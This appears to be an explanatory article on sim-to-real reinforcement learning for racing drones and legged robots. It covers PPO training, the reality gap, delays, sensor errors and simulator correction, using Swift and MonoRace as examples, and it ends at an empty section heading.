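# Sim-to-real reinforcement learning for autonomous robots and drones

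## Reinforcement learning, simulators and robots that act alone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. For robots, this training mostly takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body would move. The training produces a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that turns what the robot observes into an action. Engineers then copy the policy onto the physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, credit this approach with four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain, robot hands that handle objects, and drones that outfly human champions.

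Drone racing shows all the parts of the method. A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, carries a camera and must fly through a series of square gates in a fixed order, as fast as it can, without a pilot. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report that their drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A team at Delft University of Technology later built MonoRace, which uses a single camera and no external positioning system. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, report that it beat three world champions in knockout heats in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and reached 28 metres per second. But at the end of the next season, in January 2026, the pilot Minchan Kim beat another team's AI drone in a best-of-nine final, according to Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing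 finale in Abu Dhabi*.

### The decision problem

The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. In MonoRace's simulator, the drone's own state consists of seventeen numbers: three for position, three for velocity, four for orientation, three for rate of rotation and four for motor speeds.

A real drone can't read most of those numbers off an instrument. It has a camera image, plus an inertial measurement unit that senses acceleration and rotation. What reaches the policy is the observation, and in MonoRace this is a list of 24 numbers, including an estimate of the drone's state and the whereabouts of the next gate. Separate software produces the estimate by finding gates in the image and comparing them with a map of the course. (Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* has the drone flying without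 a preloaded map. The paper contradicts this: the position estimate uses the gates' known coordinates.)

The action is the policy's output, here four motor commands. After each action, the policy receives a reward, which is a single number. MonoRace's reward increases with the distance gained towards the next gate, up to a speed cap that the engineers could lower to get a more cautious policy. It can also include a bonus for passing a gate. There are deductions for spinning fast, for crossing a gate off-centre and for letting the next gate drift more than 60 degrees from the camera's axis. A crash deducts 10 points, and hitting a gate also ends the run, so the policy loses any later reward. An early policy switched the motors between minimum and maximum so violently that they overheated, because training optimises only the reward as written and the reward did not yet penalise this behaviour.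 The team then added a deduction for abrupt changes.

The last ingredient is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the discount is 0.99 and the policy acts 100 times a second, passing a gate one second from now counts for about 37 percent as much as passing it immediately.

Researchers put these pieces together as a partially observable Markov decision process. Aljalbout and colleagues write it as a list of seven things: the possible states $\mathcal{S}$, the possible actions $\mathcal{A}$, a rule $\mathcal{T}$ for how an action changes the state, the reward function $\mathcal{R}$, the possible observations $\mathcal{Z}$, a sensor model $\mathcal{O}$ that turns a state into an observation, and the discount $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to determine what can come next, with no need for the earlier history.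 "Partially observable" means that the policy never gets the state itself. The goal is the policy $\pi^*$ that satisfies

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathcal{R}(s_t,\pi(b_t))\right]$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest total reward on average. $\mathbb{E}$ is that average, taken over everything that chance can vary, such as starting positions or sensor noise. The sum runs over time steps $t$, $s_t$ is the true state at step $t$, and $\gamma^t$ shrinks rewards more the later they come. The policy acts on the belief $b_t$, which in theory is a full probability distribution over states given all past actions and observations. In practice engineers use something much smaller, which for both racing drones is essentially one best estimate of the state. Bahnam and colleagues list this among their system's weaknesses, because the control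 network treats the estimate as perfect when it never is.

### One training cycle

Both teams trained with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. It needs two networks. One is the policy. The other, the value network, predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation, and it stays behind when training ends. A cycle goes like this:

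1. Many simulated copies of the drone fly with the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The policy's output during training is slightly random, typically a draw from a bell curve whose centre the network sets, so copies in similar positions try different things.
2. The program logs each observation, action and reward.
3. For each action it computes an advantage: the reward that actually followed, plus the value network's prediction for the point where the recording stops, minus what that network had predicted beforehand. A positive advantage means that things went better than expected.
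4. It adjusts the policy's weights to make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, going over the same batch several times. It also corrects the value network's predictions.
5. The new policy replaces the old one in every copy, and the flying starts again.

Step 4 can go badly wrong. The batch describes what happened under the old policy, and if the weights move too far the batch stops being a guide to anything. PPO's answer is to limit what a single update can gain. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the probability of the logged action under the new weights $\theta$, divided by its probability under the old ones, and let $\hat{A}_t$ be the advantage. PPO maximises

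$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where clip holds the ratio within the stated range and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still adds nothing to the score. The same goes for a bad action once it has dropped to 0.8 times its old probability. If an update has gone the wrong way and made a bad action more likely, the minimum leaves the whole penalty in place. Strictly speaking this is a missing incentive and not a barrier, since the ratio can still drift outside the range.

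Schulman and colleagues tested how much the limit matters by comparing versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no limit, it was −0.39, worse than a random policy, mostly because of one task. Versions that instead penalised large changes scored between 0.62 and 0.74, so most of the benefit seems to come from having some limit, with clipping adding a bit more.

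### Why the trials happen in a simulator

Kaufmann and colleagues ran 100 simulated drones at once, in episodes of up to 1,500 steps, and collected 100 million steps in 50 minutes on one workstation. At 100 steps a second, a common rate for drone simulators, a single real drone would need more than eleven days of uninterrupted flight to collect the same experience, not counting battery changes and repairs. Repairs would be frequent because a policy that starts from random weights crashes constantly. In the simulator, a crash lowers the reward by a few points and the drone is reset. Guido de Croon of the Delft team told Live Science that the learning takes "millions of tries".

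Being able to reset the simulator to any starting point also helps training. Swift's simulated drones began each episode at a random gate, and most of MonoRace's training runs began at random points anywhere in the hall, so the policy could practise the end of the course before it had mastered the beginning. The simulator also provides the exact state. During training, Kaufmann and colleagues gave the true position, orientation and velocity to the value network, but never to the policy.

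The number of simulated copies trained at once has grown. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used hundreds of quadrotors, which together produced up to 25,000 steps a second. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) shows 4,096 copies of a small humanoid learning to jump at the same time. The growth came largely from moving the physics onto graphics processors (GPUs). Older set-ups computed the physics on ordinary processors and ran the neural network on a GPU, so data had to move between the two at every step. With everything on one chip, according to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), training on many tasks at once fell from days or weeks on thousands of processor cores to hours on a single GPU. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes the successor to one of the main GPU simulators,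 reports a similar drop from days to hours. *UniLab* (May 2026) calls large-scale GPU simulation standard practice, but proposes moving the physics back to ordinary processors and keeping only the learning on the GPU. Swift trained with 100 copies, so using thousands is a convenience for a problem of that size, though they are needed more for harder tasks and for robots that are harder to control.

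MonoRace's simulator advances time by a hundredth of a second at each step. It takes the four motor commands and works out the speed at which each motor would eventually settle. Real motors lag, so the simulated ones close only part of the gap to that speed in each step, 40 percent with the team's nominal time constant of 0.025 seconds. The simulator then computes thrust, drag and the turning forces on the body from the motor speeds and the drone's motion through the air. These give the acceleration and the change in rotation. It multiplies each rate of change by 0.01 seconds and adds the result to the old state to get the new one. It then checks whether the drone has passed a gate, hit one or left the hall, and returns a reward and an observation. Some simulators take several smaller physics steps for each decision of the policy. A speed comparison in *QuadSwarm* (2023) used 200 physics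 steps and 100 decisions a second.

Engineers choose how much detail a simulator includes. MonoRace's simulator treats the drone as a single point when checking for collisions, and it renders no camera images because the control network doesn't take images as input. Swift's simulator includes the drop in battery voltage under load and reproduces the flight controller's quirks. No simulator matches the world exactly, and this difference, called the reality gap, is why a policy that scores very well in simulation can still fail on hardware.

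### Imitation learning

Some drone work uses imitation learning, which is easy to confuse with reinforcement learning because researchers often combine the two. Imitation learning has no reward. A teacher, either a person or another policy, supplies the right action for each situation, and training reduces the difference between the student's action and the teacher's. This takes far fewer trials than reinforcement learning, but the student can't discover actions better than the teacher's.

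The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the student on recordings of the teacher. A small error then takes the student into a situation the recordings don't cover, where its next action is worse, and the errors accumulate. DAgger reduces this problem by letting the student fly more and more of the time while the teacher supplies the correct action for each situation the student reaches.

Xing, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Imitation for Vision-Based Agile Flight*, compared the approaches on a hard version of the gate problem, in which the policy gets camera images and no state estimate. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with access to the exact state, had a student copy it from images, and then improved the student by further reinforcement learning. On three simulated tracks, with the same number of samples for every method,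 this combination succeeded in 76 to 85 percent of trials. DAgger alone succeeded in 57 to 64 percent, with slower laps. Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning from scratch never succeeded.

Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that races, since the teacher was trained that way. The last result was zero because the policy had to learn from scratch, from images, with a limited number of samples. Swift and MonoRace avoid this problem by giving the policy a short list of numbers instead of an image.

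### Learned, still learning, and acting alone

MonoRace's policy was trained in a simulator, does not change during flight, and flies the drone without a pilot. Any one of these properties could be different without changing the other two.

The Delft team trained several networks over the course of the competition and produced the fastest by retraining an earlier one, all in simulation. The drone flew with fixed weights and no further training on the real machine, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. Most learned drone controllers work this way, according to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes one that keeps learning in flight. That drone starts with a cautious policy, trained within seconds on a crude model of a quadrotor. As it flies, the system uses the flight data to correct the model and the corrected model to update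 the policy. In about 100 seconds of flight, the top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. A drone that "learned to fly" may therefore have finished learning before take-off or still be learning in the air. The second kind is much harder to test in advance because its policy changes during flight.

A robot can act alone without learning. *DeepPilot*, a paper on racing drones, defines flying a track autonomously as doing so without a pilot or any other human intervention. By that definition, the entrants in the first autonomous drone races, in 2016 and 2017, flew autonomously using conventional image processing and hand-designed flight control, though their top speeds were only 0.6 and 0.7 metres per second. Hand-designed methods have improved greatly since. When Kaufmann and colleagues compared controllers in simulation, a conventional controller following a precomputed optimal path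 set the fastest lap when the physics were idealised and the drone's state was exactly known. Under more realistic conditions, it could not finish one lap. Modular designs are also still in use. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a drone with separate modules for perception, estimation, planning and control. It competed in the championship that MonoRace won and reached 43.2 kilometres per hour in the main time trial.

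A learned policy can fly a drone without choosing where it goes. *Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025) reports a policy that, in one test, had to hold whatever tilt it was commanded to, up to about 30 degrees, running roughly 400 times a second. In another test, the experimenters cut the motors in mid-air, let the drone tumble for one to three seconds and then handed control to the policy, which recovered in all 13 trials. Another program supplied the tilt commands in the first test, but a person with a controller could supply them without any change to the network. Whether a person must approve what a drone does, can only interrupt it, or has no part in it depends on the system built around the policy, not on the training method.

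## The gap between the simulator and the real world

Roboticists use "sim-to-real gap" to mean two things. One is the reality gap, a property of the simulator. The other, which Aljalbout and colleagues call the performance gap, is how much a particular policy's results change when it moves from the simulator to the robot.

The reality gap has two main parts, one for dynamics and one for perception. Let $\mathcal{M}_s$ be the simulated decision problem and $\mathcal{M}_r$ the real one. Then

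$$G_{\text{dyn}}(\mathcal{M}_s,\mathcal{M}_r)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\left(\mathcal{T}_s(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{T}_r(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}}(\mathcal{M}_s,\mathcal{M}_r)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{S}_r}\left[D\left(\mathcal{O}_s(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{O}_r(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

For a robot in state $s$ that takes action $a$, $\mathcal{T}_s$ gives the simulator's probabilities for the next state and $\mathcal{T}_r$ gives the real ones. $\mathcal{O}_s$ and $\mathcal{O}_r$ are the corresponding probabilities for sensor readings in state $s$. $D$ is an unspecified measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Both averages run over states that occur in the real world ($\mathcal{S}_r$ in the second formula), so a simulator can be badly wrong about situations the real robot seldom reaches and still have a small reality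 gap.

The performance gap compares two scores of one policy $\pi$:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\mathcal{M}_s,\mathcal{M}_r,\pi)=\left|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi)-J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\right|$$

$J$ is the expected total of discounted rewards, which training maximises. Engineers want a high real score, and a small gap between simulation and reality is useful because it lets them trust the simulated score. Aljalbout and colleagues give a small performance gap as the objective of sim-to-real transfer. Taken literally, this objective is too weak, because a policy that leaves the drone on the floor in both worlds has a gap of zero.

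### Accurate simulators and failing policies

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that a less accurate simulator produced policies that transferred better to four-legged robots navigating unfamiliar buildings. One simulator computed leg forces and contacts 240 times a second. The other ignored the legs and, once a second, moved the robot's body to wherever the commanded velocity would put it. On a real Spot robot, the policy from the simpler simulator reached its goal in all five test episodes, while policies from the detailed one succeeded in 20 to 60 percent.

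Speed explains part of this, because the crude simulator delivered ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The policies trained with detailed physics had also fitted the quirks of their simulator. For a smaller robot, the success rate of such policies fell from 49.8 to 22.3 percent when they moved to a second simulator built on the same physics engine. However, Spot comes with its manufacturer's own walking controller, so the crude simulator left out a problem that was already solved on the real robot. Five episodes is also a very small sample.

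*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studied neural networks that simulate a four-legged robot by repeatedly predicting its next state from their own earlier predictions. An ordinary physics engine stood in for the real robot. Singh took a published network in which policies learned to walk and made 18 copies, each with a little extra training on data from the engine. Every copy predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but in 13 of them, most of the policies trained there failed to walk. The three copies with the lowest one-step error were among those 13. All 18 copies came from one network and the study used no hardware, so the proportions may not carry over to other robots. Prediction accuracy was probably a poor guide to training success because Singh measured it on recordings of good walking, while policies in training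 reach states far from those recordings. That problem is not specific to this robot.

Simulators can be too crude. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) argues that simplified drone physics leaves a gap at deployment and limits the drone's agility. How much detail a simulator needs seems to depend on what the policy commands. A policy that issues a walking velocity once a second doesn't need a simulation of the leg joints, but one that drives motors directly, as MonoRace's does, needs a reasonably accurate motor model. Consistent with this, *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (2017) found that a simple simulator covering the main sources of uncertainty produced better policies for a real robot pivoting an object than high-fidelity simulators did. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, adds that realistic constraints can hinder exploration during training.

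### Where the two worlds differ

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to four sources: dynamics, perception, actuation and system design.

Contact is a large part of the dynamics problem for robots that walk or hold things. Real surfaces deform, friction changes with sliding speed, and a fingertip can suddenly go from sticking to slipping. To run faster, simulators model contact as a few points with a simple friction rule, or as stiff springs. A policy may then learn a grip that works only under the simplified model and lets the real object slip.

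Air is the main difficulty in simulating drones. Turbulence is chaotic: tiny differences in starting conditions grow into very different outcomes, so even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular gust. Simulators use formulas for thrust and drag instead. On MonoRace's fastest lap, Bahnam and colleagues recorded forces, turning moments and motor speeds well away from their simulator's nominal values. At times the measurements fell outside the range the team got by varying the simulator's parameters by 30 percent.

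Batteries cause a slower change. Voltage falls as a battery discharges, and dips further whenever the motors draw a lot of current. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, found that the top rotor speed of a 38-gram drone varies with voltage to the power of about 0.8. A fall from 4.2 to 3.7 volts therefore reduces top rotor speed by about 10 percent and, since thrust is roughly proportional to the square of rotor speed, maximum thrust by about 18 percent. The flight controller compensates at first by driving the motors harder. It can't do that once a motor is at full power, which can easily happen in a sharp turn, so a turn that is possible early in a flight may be impossible later. The team gave one policy a voltage reading as an extra input, and it flew 20 laps 4.5 percent faster than an otherwise similar policy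 without one.

The gap between simulation and reality may be large in one manoeuvre and small in another. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control for Agile Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) tested a controller that uses no learning. Its tracking error on a figure of eight was 2.5 percent higher in reality than in simulation. On a line trajectory it was 53 percent higher, with most of the difference in height. The researchers suspect that the voltage drop at the turning points was the cause.

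The rolling shutter is a good example of the gap in perception. Many cheap cameras read an image row by row, so a gate looks slanted if the camera turns during the readout. If the readout takes 10 milliseconds and the drone is rotating at 500 degrees a second, the camera turns 5 degrees between the first row and the last. A simple renderer captures the whole image at one instant and shows a square gate. The Delft team's drone had a rolling-shutter camera, and the team added artificial blur of this kind to the images that trained its gate-finding network.

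Sensor noise is harder to simulate accurately. Many simulators add an independent error to each reading, and these errors largely cancel when averaged. If 100 readings are each off by about 10 centimetres, their average is off by about 1. Real errors tend to persist, and averaging doesn't remove an error that shifts all 100 readings 10 centimetres to the left. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* reports that position estimates computed from a camera and an inertial sensor drift substantially in long, fast flights.

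A persistent accelerometer error caused both crashes in the seven flights of the MonoRace policy that won the time trial. Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and its readings became wildly wrong, which corrupted the drone's position estimate. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted real lap times closely but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately reproduce errors in the state estimate.

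Actuation covers everything between the policy's command and the resulting force. A motor's time constant is the time it takes to complete about 63 percent of a change in speed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, measured 35 milliseconds for the motors of two drones weighing 470 and 750 grams. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives about 150 milliseconds for very small drones and warns that policies trained without this lag oscillate catastrophically. Firmware between the policy and the motors may also smooth a command, limit how fast it can change or cap it, and manufacturers often restrict access to this firmware. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) singles out consumer-grade flight controllers as hard to simulate for this reason.

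System design is another source of the gap. Messages inside a simulator arrive intact and almost instantly, whereas a real radio link delays some and loses others. Robots that lose too many messages in a row commonly slow to a safe stop, but simulators almost never include this or other safety stops. In their real-world trials, Truong and colleagues left Spot's built-in collision avoidance on, set to intervene 10 centimetres from an obstacle. A policy whose commands were never overridden in training may respond badly when this happens, for example by continuing to command forward motion while the safety system blocks it.

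### Forty milliseconds of delay

Sun and colleagues measured a delay of about 90 milliseconds when a computer on the ground steered the drone by radio, and under 30 when the computer was on board. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) uses a nominal 40 milliseconds in its simulator. Suppose a real drone has that delay, its simulator has none, and it approaches a turn at 20 metres per second. The policy sends the command at the point where turning worked in simulation. The drone starts to turn

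$$20\ \text{m/s}\times 0.04\ \text{s}=0.8\ \text{m}$$

too late. After a 90-degree turn, its whole path is 0.8 metres to one side of where it should be. The gates on MonoRace's track were 1.5 metres wide inside, which puts the frame 0.75 metres from the centre, so a drone that should have flown through the middle hits the frame.

Gentler turns produce a smaller sideways shift, equal to $0.8\sin\varphi$ metres for a turn through an angle $\varphi$. A drone 30 centimetres across has 0.6 metres to spare on each side, so it gets through after turns of up to about 49 degrees. The shift also depends on speed. At 1 metre per second, the drone travels only 4 centimetres during the same delay. The delay also does much less harm if the simulator includes it, because the policy learns to send the command earlier.

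The calculation ignores the policy's ability to steer back on course. Those corrections are also 40 milliseconds late, which hardly matters for a slow drift. But a drone that rocks from side to side 12.5 times a second completes half a cycle in 40 milliseconds, so a command meant to oppose the motion arrives when the drone is already swinging the other way and makes the rocking worse.

Oscillation in a real robot is a common sign of a delay that the simulator lacks. In *RAPTOR* (2025), one policy flew ten different drones, some of which bobbed slowly up and down. The researchers reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), the policy for a drone that lands on wheels did not transfer to the hardware at all unless training included motor lag and a 20-millisecond observation delay.

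### How optimisation finds the errors

A simulator's errors hurt a trained policy more often than they help it. Training makes actions more likely if they score well in the simulator, and an action can score well either because it is good or because of an error in the simulator.

When the policy with the highest simulated score is chosen, that score tends to overestimate its real performance, even if the simulator has no bias for or against any single policy. The overestimate grows as the search covers more policies. Suppose ten policies would each earn 50 points on the real robot, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The winner will score about 65 on average in simulation, but 50 on the real robot. With a thousand policies, the winner will average about 82 in simulation and still earn 50 in reality.

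Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias:

$$b=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\max_{\theta}\hat{J}_n(\theta)\right]-\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]\ \geq\ 0$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, and $\xi$ is the set of physical parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as mass or friction. $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is a policy's average score over $n$ simulators with randomly drawn parameters. The first term is the apparent score of the best policy in those simulators, averaged over random draws of the simulators. The second is the best average score that any policy can achieve over the full range of parameters. The difference can't be negative, because the policy that scores best in a given set of simulators does at least as well there as the policy that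 is best over the full range, whose scores average out to the second term.

In Singh's experiments, some of the networks learned from 200 seconds of recorded walking in which the robot never fell. When used as simulators, these networks predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of episodes, but policies trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes in the physics engine. The simulated states and commands of these policies were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the published walking policy. Training had pushed the policies into a region where the networks had no data and almost never predicted a fall, so falling had almost no effect on what the policies learned.

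A reality gap averaged over real states can hide large errors at particular states. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a limit on how much performance a policy can lose in transfer, but the proof assumes that the simulator's error is small at every state and action, which is a much stronger condition than a small average error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead treats fitting a simulator as a game in which one player adjusts the simulator and the other looks for the policy whose simulated and real scores differ most.

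### Failure to transfer and failure to generalise

A policy can fail on a real robot for reasons unrelated to the simulator's accuracy. In a race between four AI drones in Abu Dhabi, MonoRace caught up with slower drones and flew into one of them. It failed to generalise to a new task and would have hit a drone in simulation too, because it had no means of detecting other drones.

Running a policy in a simulated copy of the place where it failed shows whether the problem is generalisation or transfer. A policy that fails in the copy too has not generalised, while one that fails only in the real place has not transferred. Truong and colleagues could check this because they scanned the office lobby they used for testing, arranged the furniture to match the scan and ran the same five episodes in both. The scan was not part of the training data, so success in the copy meant that the policy could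 handle a new building. The policy from the crude simulator succeeded in both and took similar paths. The policies trained with detailed physics took real paths that did not resemble their simulated ones, which points to a transfer problem. Generalising to new tracks requires varied training environments, which more accurate physics does not provide.

### Reducing the gap or tolerating it

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the remedies into methods that reduce the reality gap and methods that overcome it. Engineers can reduce the gap by measuring the robot and setting the simulator's parameters to match (system identification), or by fitting a residual model to the errors that remain. They can also choose inputs that are easier to simulate, such as depth instead of colour images, or run the robot more slowly. Methods that overcome the gap make the policy work despite the simulator's faults.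 The best known is domain randomisation, which trains the policy across many simulations with randomly varied parameters. Other methods adapt the policy to the robot it is running on.

The survey recommends reducing the gap as far as possible, training the policy to tolerate the rest, testing on the real robot, and then correcting the simulator and training again. Teams differ in how much they rely on the first two steps. Sun and colleagues identified their drones' physical parameters precisely enough that they saw no need to randomise them, while Bahnam and colleagues used a simplified simulator and varied most of its parameters by 40 percent or more. Both teams achieved zero-shot transfer.

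## Correcting the simulator with measurements from the robot

When a real drone climbs more slowly than its simulated copy, system identification adjusts the simulator's existing parameters, such as the drone's mass or motor strength, until the two climbs match. A residual model learns how far the simulated acceleration is off in each situation, and the simulator adds that amount to its own result without changing those parameters. Reconstruction of the real scene, often called real-to-sim, corrects how the scene looks rather than how the drone moves. It replaces an invented scene with a copy of the real one, built from photographs or video, so that simulated camera images look like real ones.

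### Fitting the physical parameters

System identification needs a recording of the commands a robot received and the motion that followed. A search program then looks for the parameters $p$ that minimise

$$E(p)=\sum_{t}\left\|y_{\text{sim}}(t,p)-y_{\text{real}}(t)\right\|$$

where $y_{\text{real}}(t)$ is the measured position of the joints at time $t$, and $y_{\text{sim}}(t,p)$ is their position in a simulator that receives the same commands. The search can be crude. A genetic algorithm tries many settings, keeps those with the smallest error, changes them slightly at random and tries again.

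In *Enhancing Sim2Real Transfer for Torque-Controlled Robots through Real2Sim Dynamics Estimation*, Bargellini, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) used measurements from a Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints, to correct its simulator. Their policy commands torque, the turning force at each joint. When an arm takes position commands, its built-in controller pushes harder if friction holds a joint back. Torque control doesn't make this correction, so any friction missing from the simulator makes the real arm move differently from the simulated one. The team measured static friction separately, by slowly raising the torque on each joint until it moved. The fifth joint needed 0.44 newton-metres in one direction and 0.67 in the other. A genetic algorithm then changed the inertias of the arm's links by between −27 and +37 percent and raised the main friction coefficient of every joint, sixfold in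 the first. The real arm came close to its targets, but the evidence is mostly plots of four reaching movements. The paper reports no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much the fitting helped the policy.

Fitted values may differ from the true ones. The fitted formula puts friction in the first joint at about 1.6 newton-metres at high speed, although 0.65 was enough to set it moving. Friction can rise with speed, but the friction term may also be compensating for another error in the model. A value that compensates for one simulator's faults could be wrong in another. *Too Much of a Good Thing* warns that identification results may not carry over between simulators, which makes it harder for a team to switch from the one it started with.

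The recorded motion also has to depend on the parameters being fitted. A joint turning at constant speed can be used to estimate friction but not inertia, which only matters when the speed changes. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a robot arm's friction, motor inertia and motor delay to a movement that swings back and forth faster and faster. The typical error in joint angle fell from about 7 degrees, with all three parameters set to zero, to under 2, which was accurate enough for a policy that inserts a peg into a hole. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) designs the motion so that the effects of different parameters are easier to tell apart. On a real Booster K1 humanoid, the resulting parameters made the simulator match the robot's behaviour more closely.

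No parameter value can produce an effect that the simulator's formulas leave out. For example, a simulator that treats a rubber fingertip as rigid has no parameter that would make the fingertip bend.

### Fitting the errors that remain

A residual model can cover such effects because it doesn't need a formula for them. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) defines the residual for a quadrotor as

$$a_{\text{res}}=a_{\text{real}}-a_{\text{sim}}$$

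the measured acceleration minus the one the physics formulas give for the same state and command. A small neural network takes 19 numbers, 15 for the drone's state and 4 for the command, and learns to predict $a_{\text{res}}$. If the formulas give 20 metres per second squared in a certain turn and the real drone manages 18.5, the network should output −1.5 there.

A network can also correct the command before it enters the simulator. *Contact-UAN* (2026) does this for humanoid robots, so that the simulated joint responds like the real one. The simulator still computes contacts and motion, so the network has little to learn, but this method can only fix errors that a different command could have fixed.

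Both versions need a robot that already moves reasonably well, because one that falls over at once yields little useful data. *Contact-UAN* first trained a walking policy on randomised simulations, then recorded the real robot using it. *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026) points out another weakness of learned models, which is that small errors grow when a simulator runs on its own predictions. An acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts a drone 5 centimetres off after one second and 1.25 metres off after five, if nothing corrects its course.

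### Fifty seconds of real flight

Swift, a racing drone from 2023, is the best-known example of this approach. Kaufmann and colleagues fitted one model to the errors in the simulator's physics and another to the errors in the drone's perception.

Swift estimates the drone's position in two ways. Visual-inertial odometry tracks points in the camera image from frame to frame and combines them with measured acceleration and rotation. It gives an estimate 100 times a second, but its errors add up. The second method uses a neural network to find the corners of the gates in the image, then calculates the drone's position from these corners and a map of the gates, much as MonoRace does. A Kalman filter, which gives less weight to more uncertain measurements, compares the two results to estimate how far the odometry has drifted, and the software subtracts that drift. The software corrects only the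 position because the odometry already estimates orientation well.

The policy receives 31 numbers: 15 for position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate and 4 for its own previous action. It has two layers of 128 units and outputs a total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same quantities a human pilot commands. The drone's flight controller turns these into motor commands.

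The simulator had already gone through system identification before any residual model came in. The team had fitted its drag and lift coefficients to flights on the race track itself, and its copy of the flight controller predicted motor commands to within 1 percent. The rest of the procedure went as follows:

1. The team trained a first policy in this simulator.
2. The real drone flew three runs with it, about 50 seconds in total. The policy had not yet trained with the errors in Swift's own estimates, and on these runs it got its position from a motion-capture system instead, a set of fixed cameras that track markers on the drone very accurately.
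3. The drone recorded its onboard estimates during the same flights. Subtracting the motion-capture values gave the perception errors, and comparing the real accelerations with the simulated ones gave the dynamics errors.
4. The team fitted a model to each set of errors and added both to the simulator.
5. Training resumed there for another 20 million steps, a fifth of the original number. Only the policy changed, and the gate detector stayed as it was.

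The perception errors differed from one run to the next even at the same point on the track, so the team modelled them with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, here curves of error against the drone's state. It assumes that similar states have similar errors. For two states $z_i$ and $z_j$, the main part of the assumed relation between their errors is

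$$\kappa(z_i,z_j)=\sigma_f^2\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i-z_j)^{\top}L^{-2}(z_i-z_j)\right)$$

where $\sigma_f$ sets the typical size of the errors and $L$ sets the distance over which they stay related. At one such distance apart, two errors have a correlation of 0.61, and at three the correlation is about 0.01. The recorded flights narrow the distribution to curves that fit the data.

Swift used nine Gaussian processes to model errors, three each for position, velocity and orientation. During further training, the simulator drew error curves from them and added these to what the policy received. A simulated drone might get a position 20 centimetres too far left throughout a turn, as happens with real drift.

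The dynamics errors were mostly the same each time, so a simpler model, nearest-neighbour regression, was enough. For a given state and commanded thrust, it finds the five most similar moments among 800 to 1,000 recorded ones and uses their acceleration errors.

### Fifteen wins and ten losses

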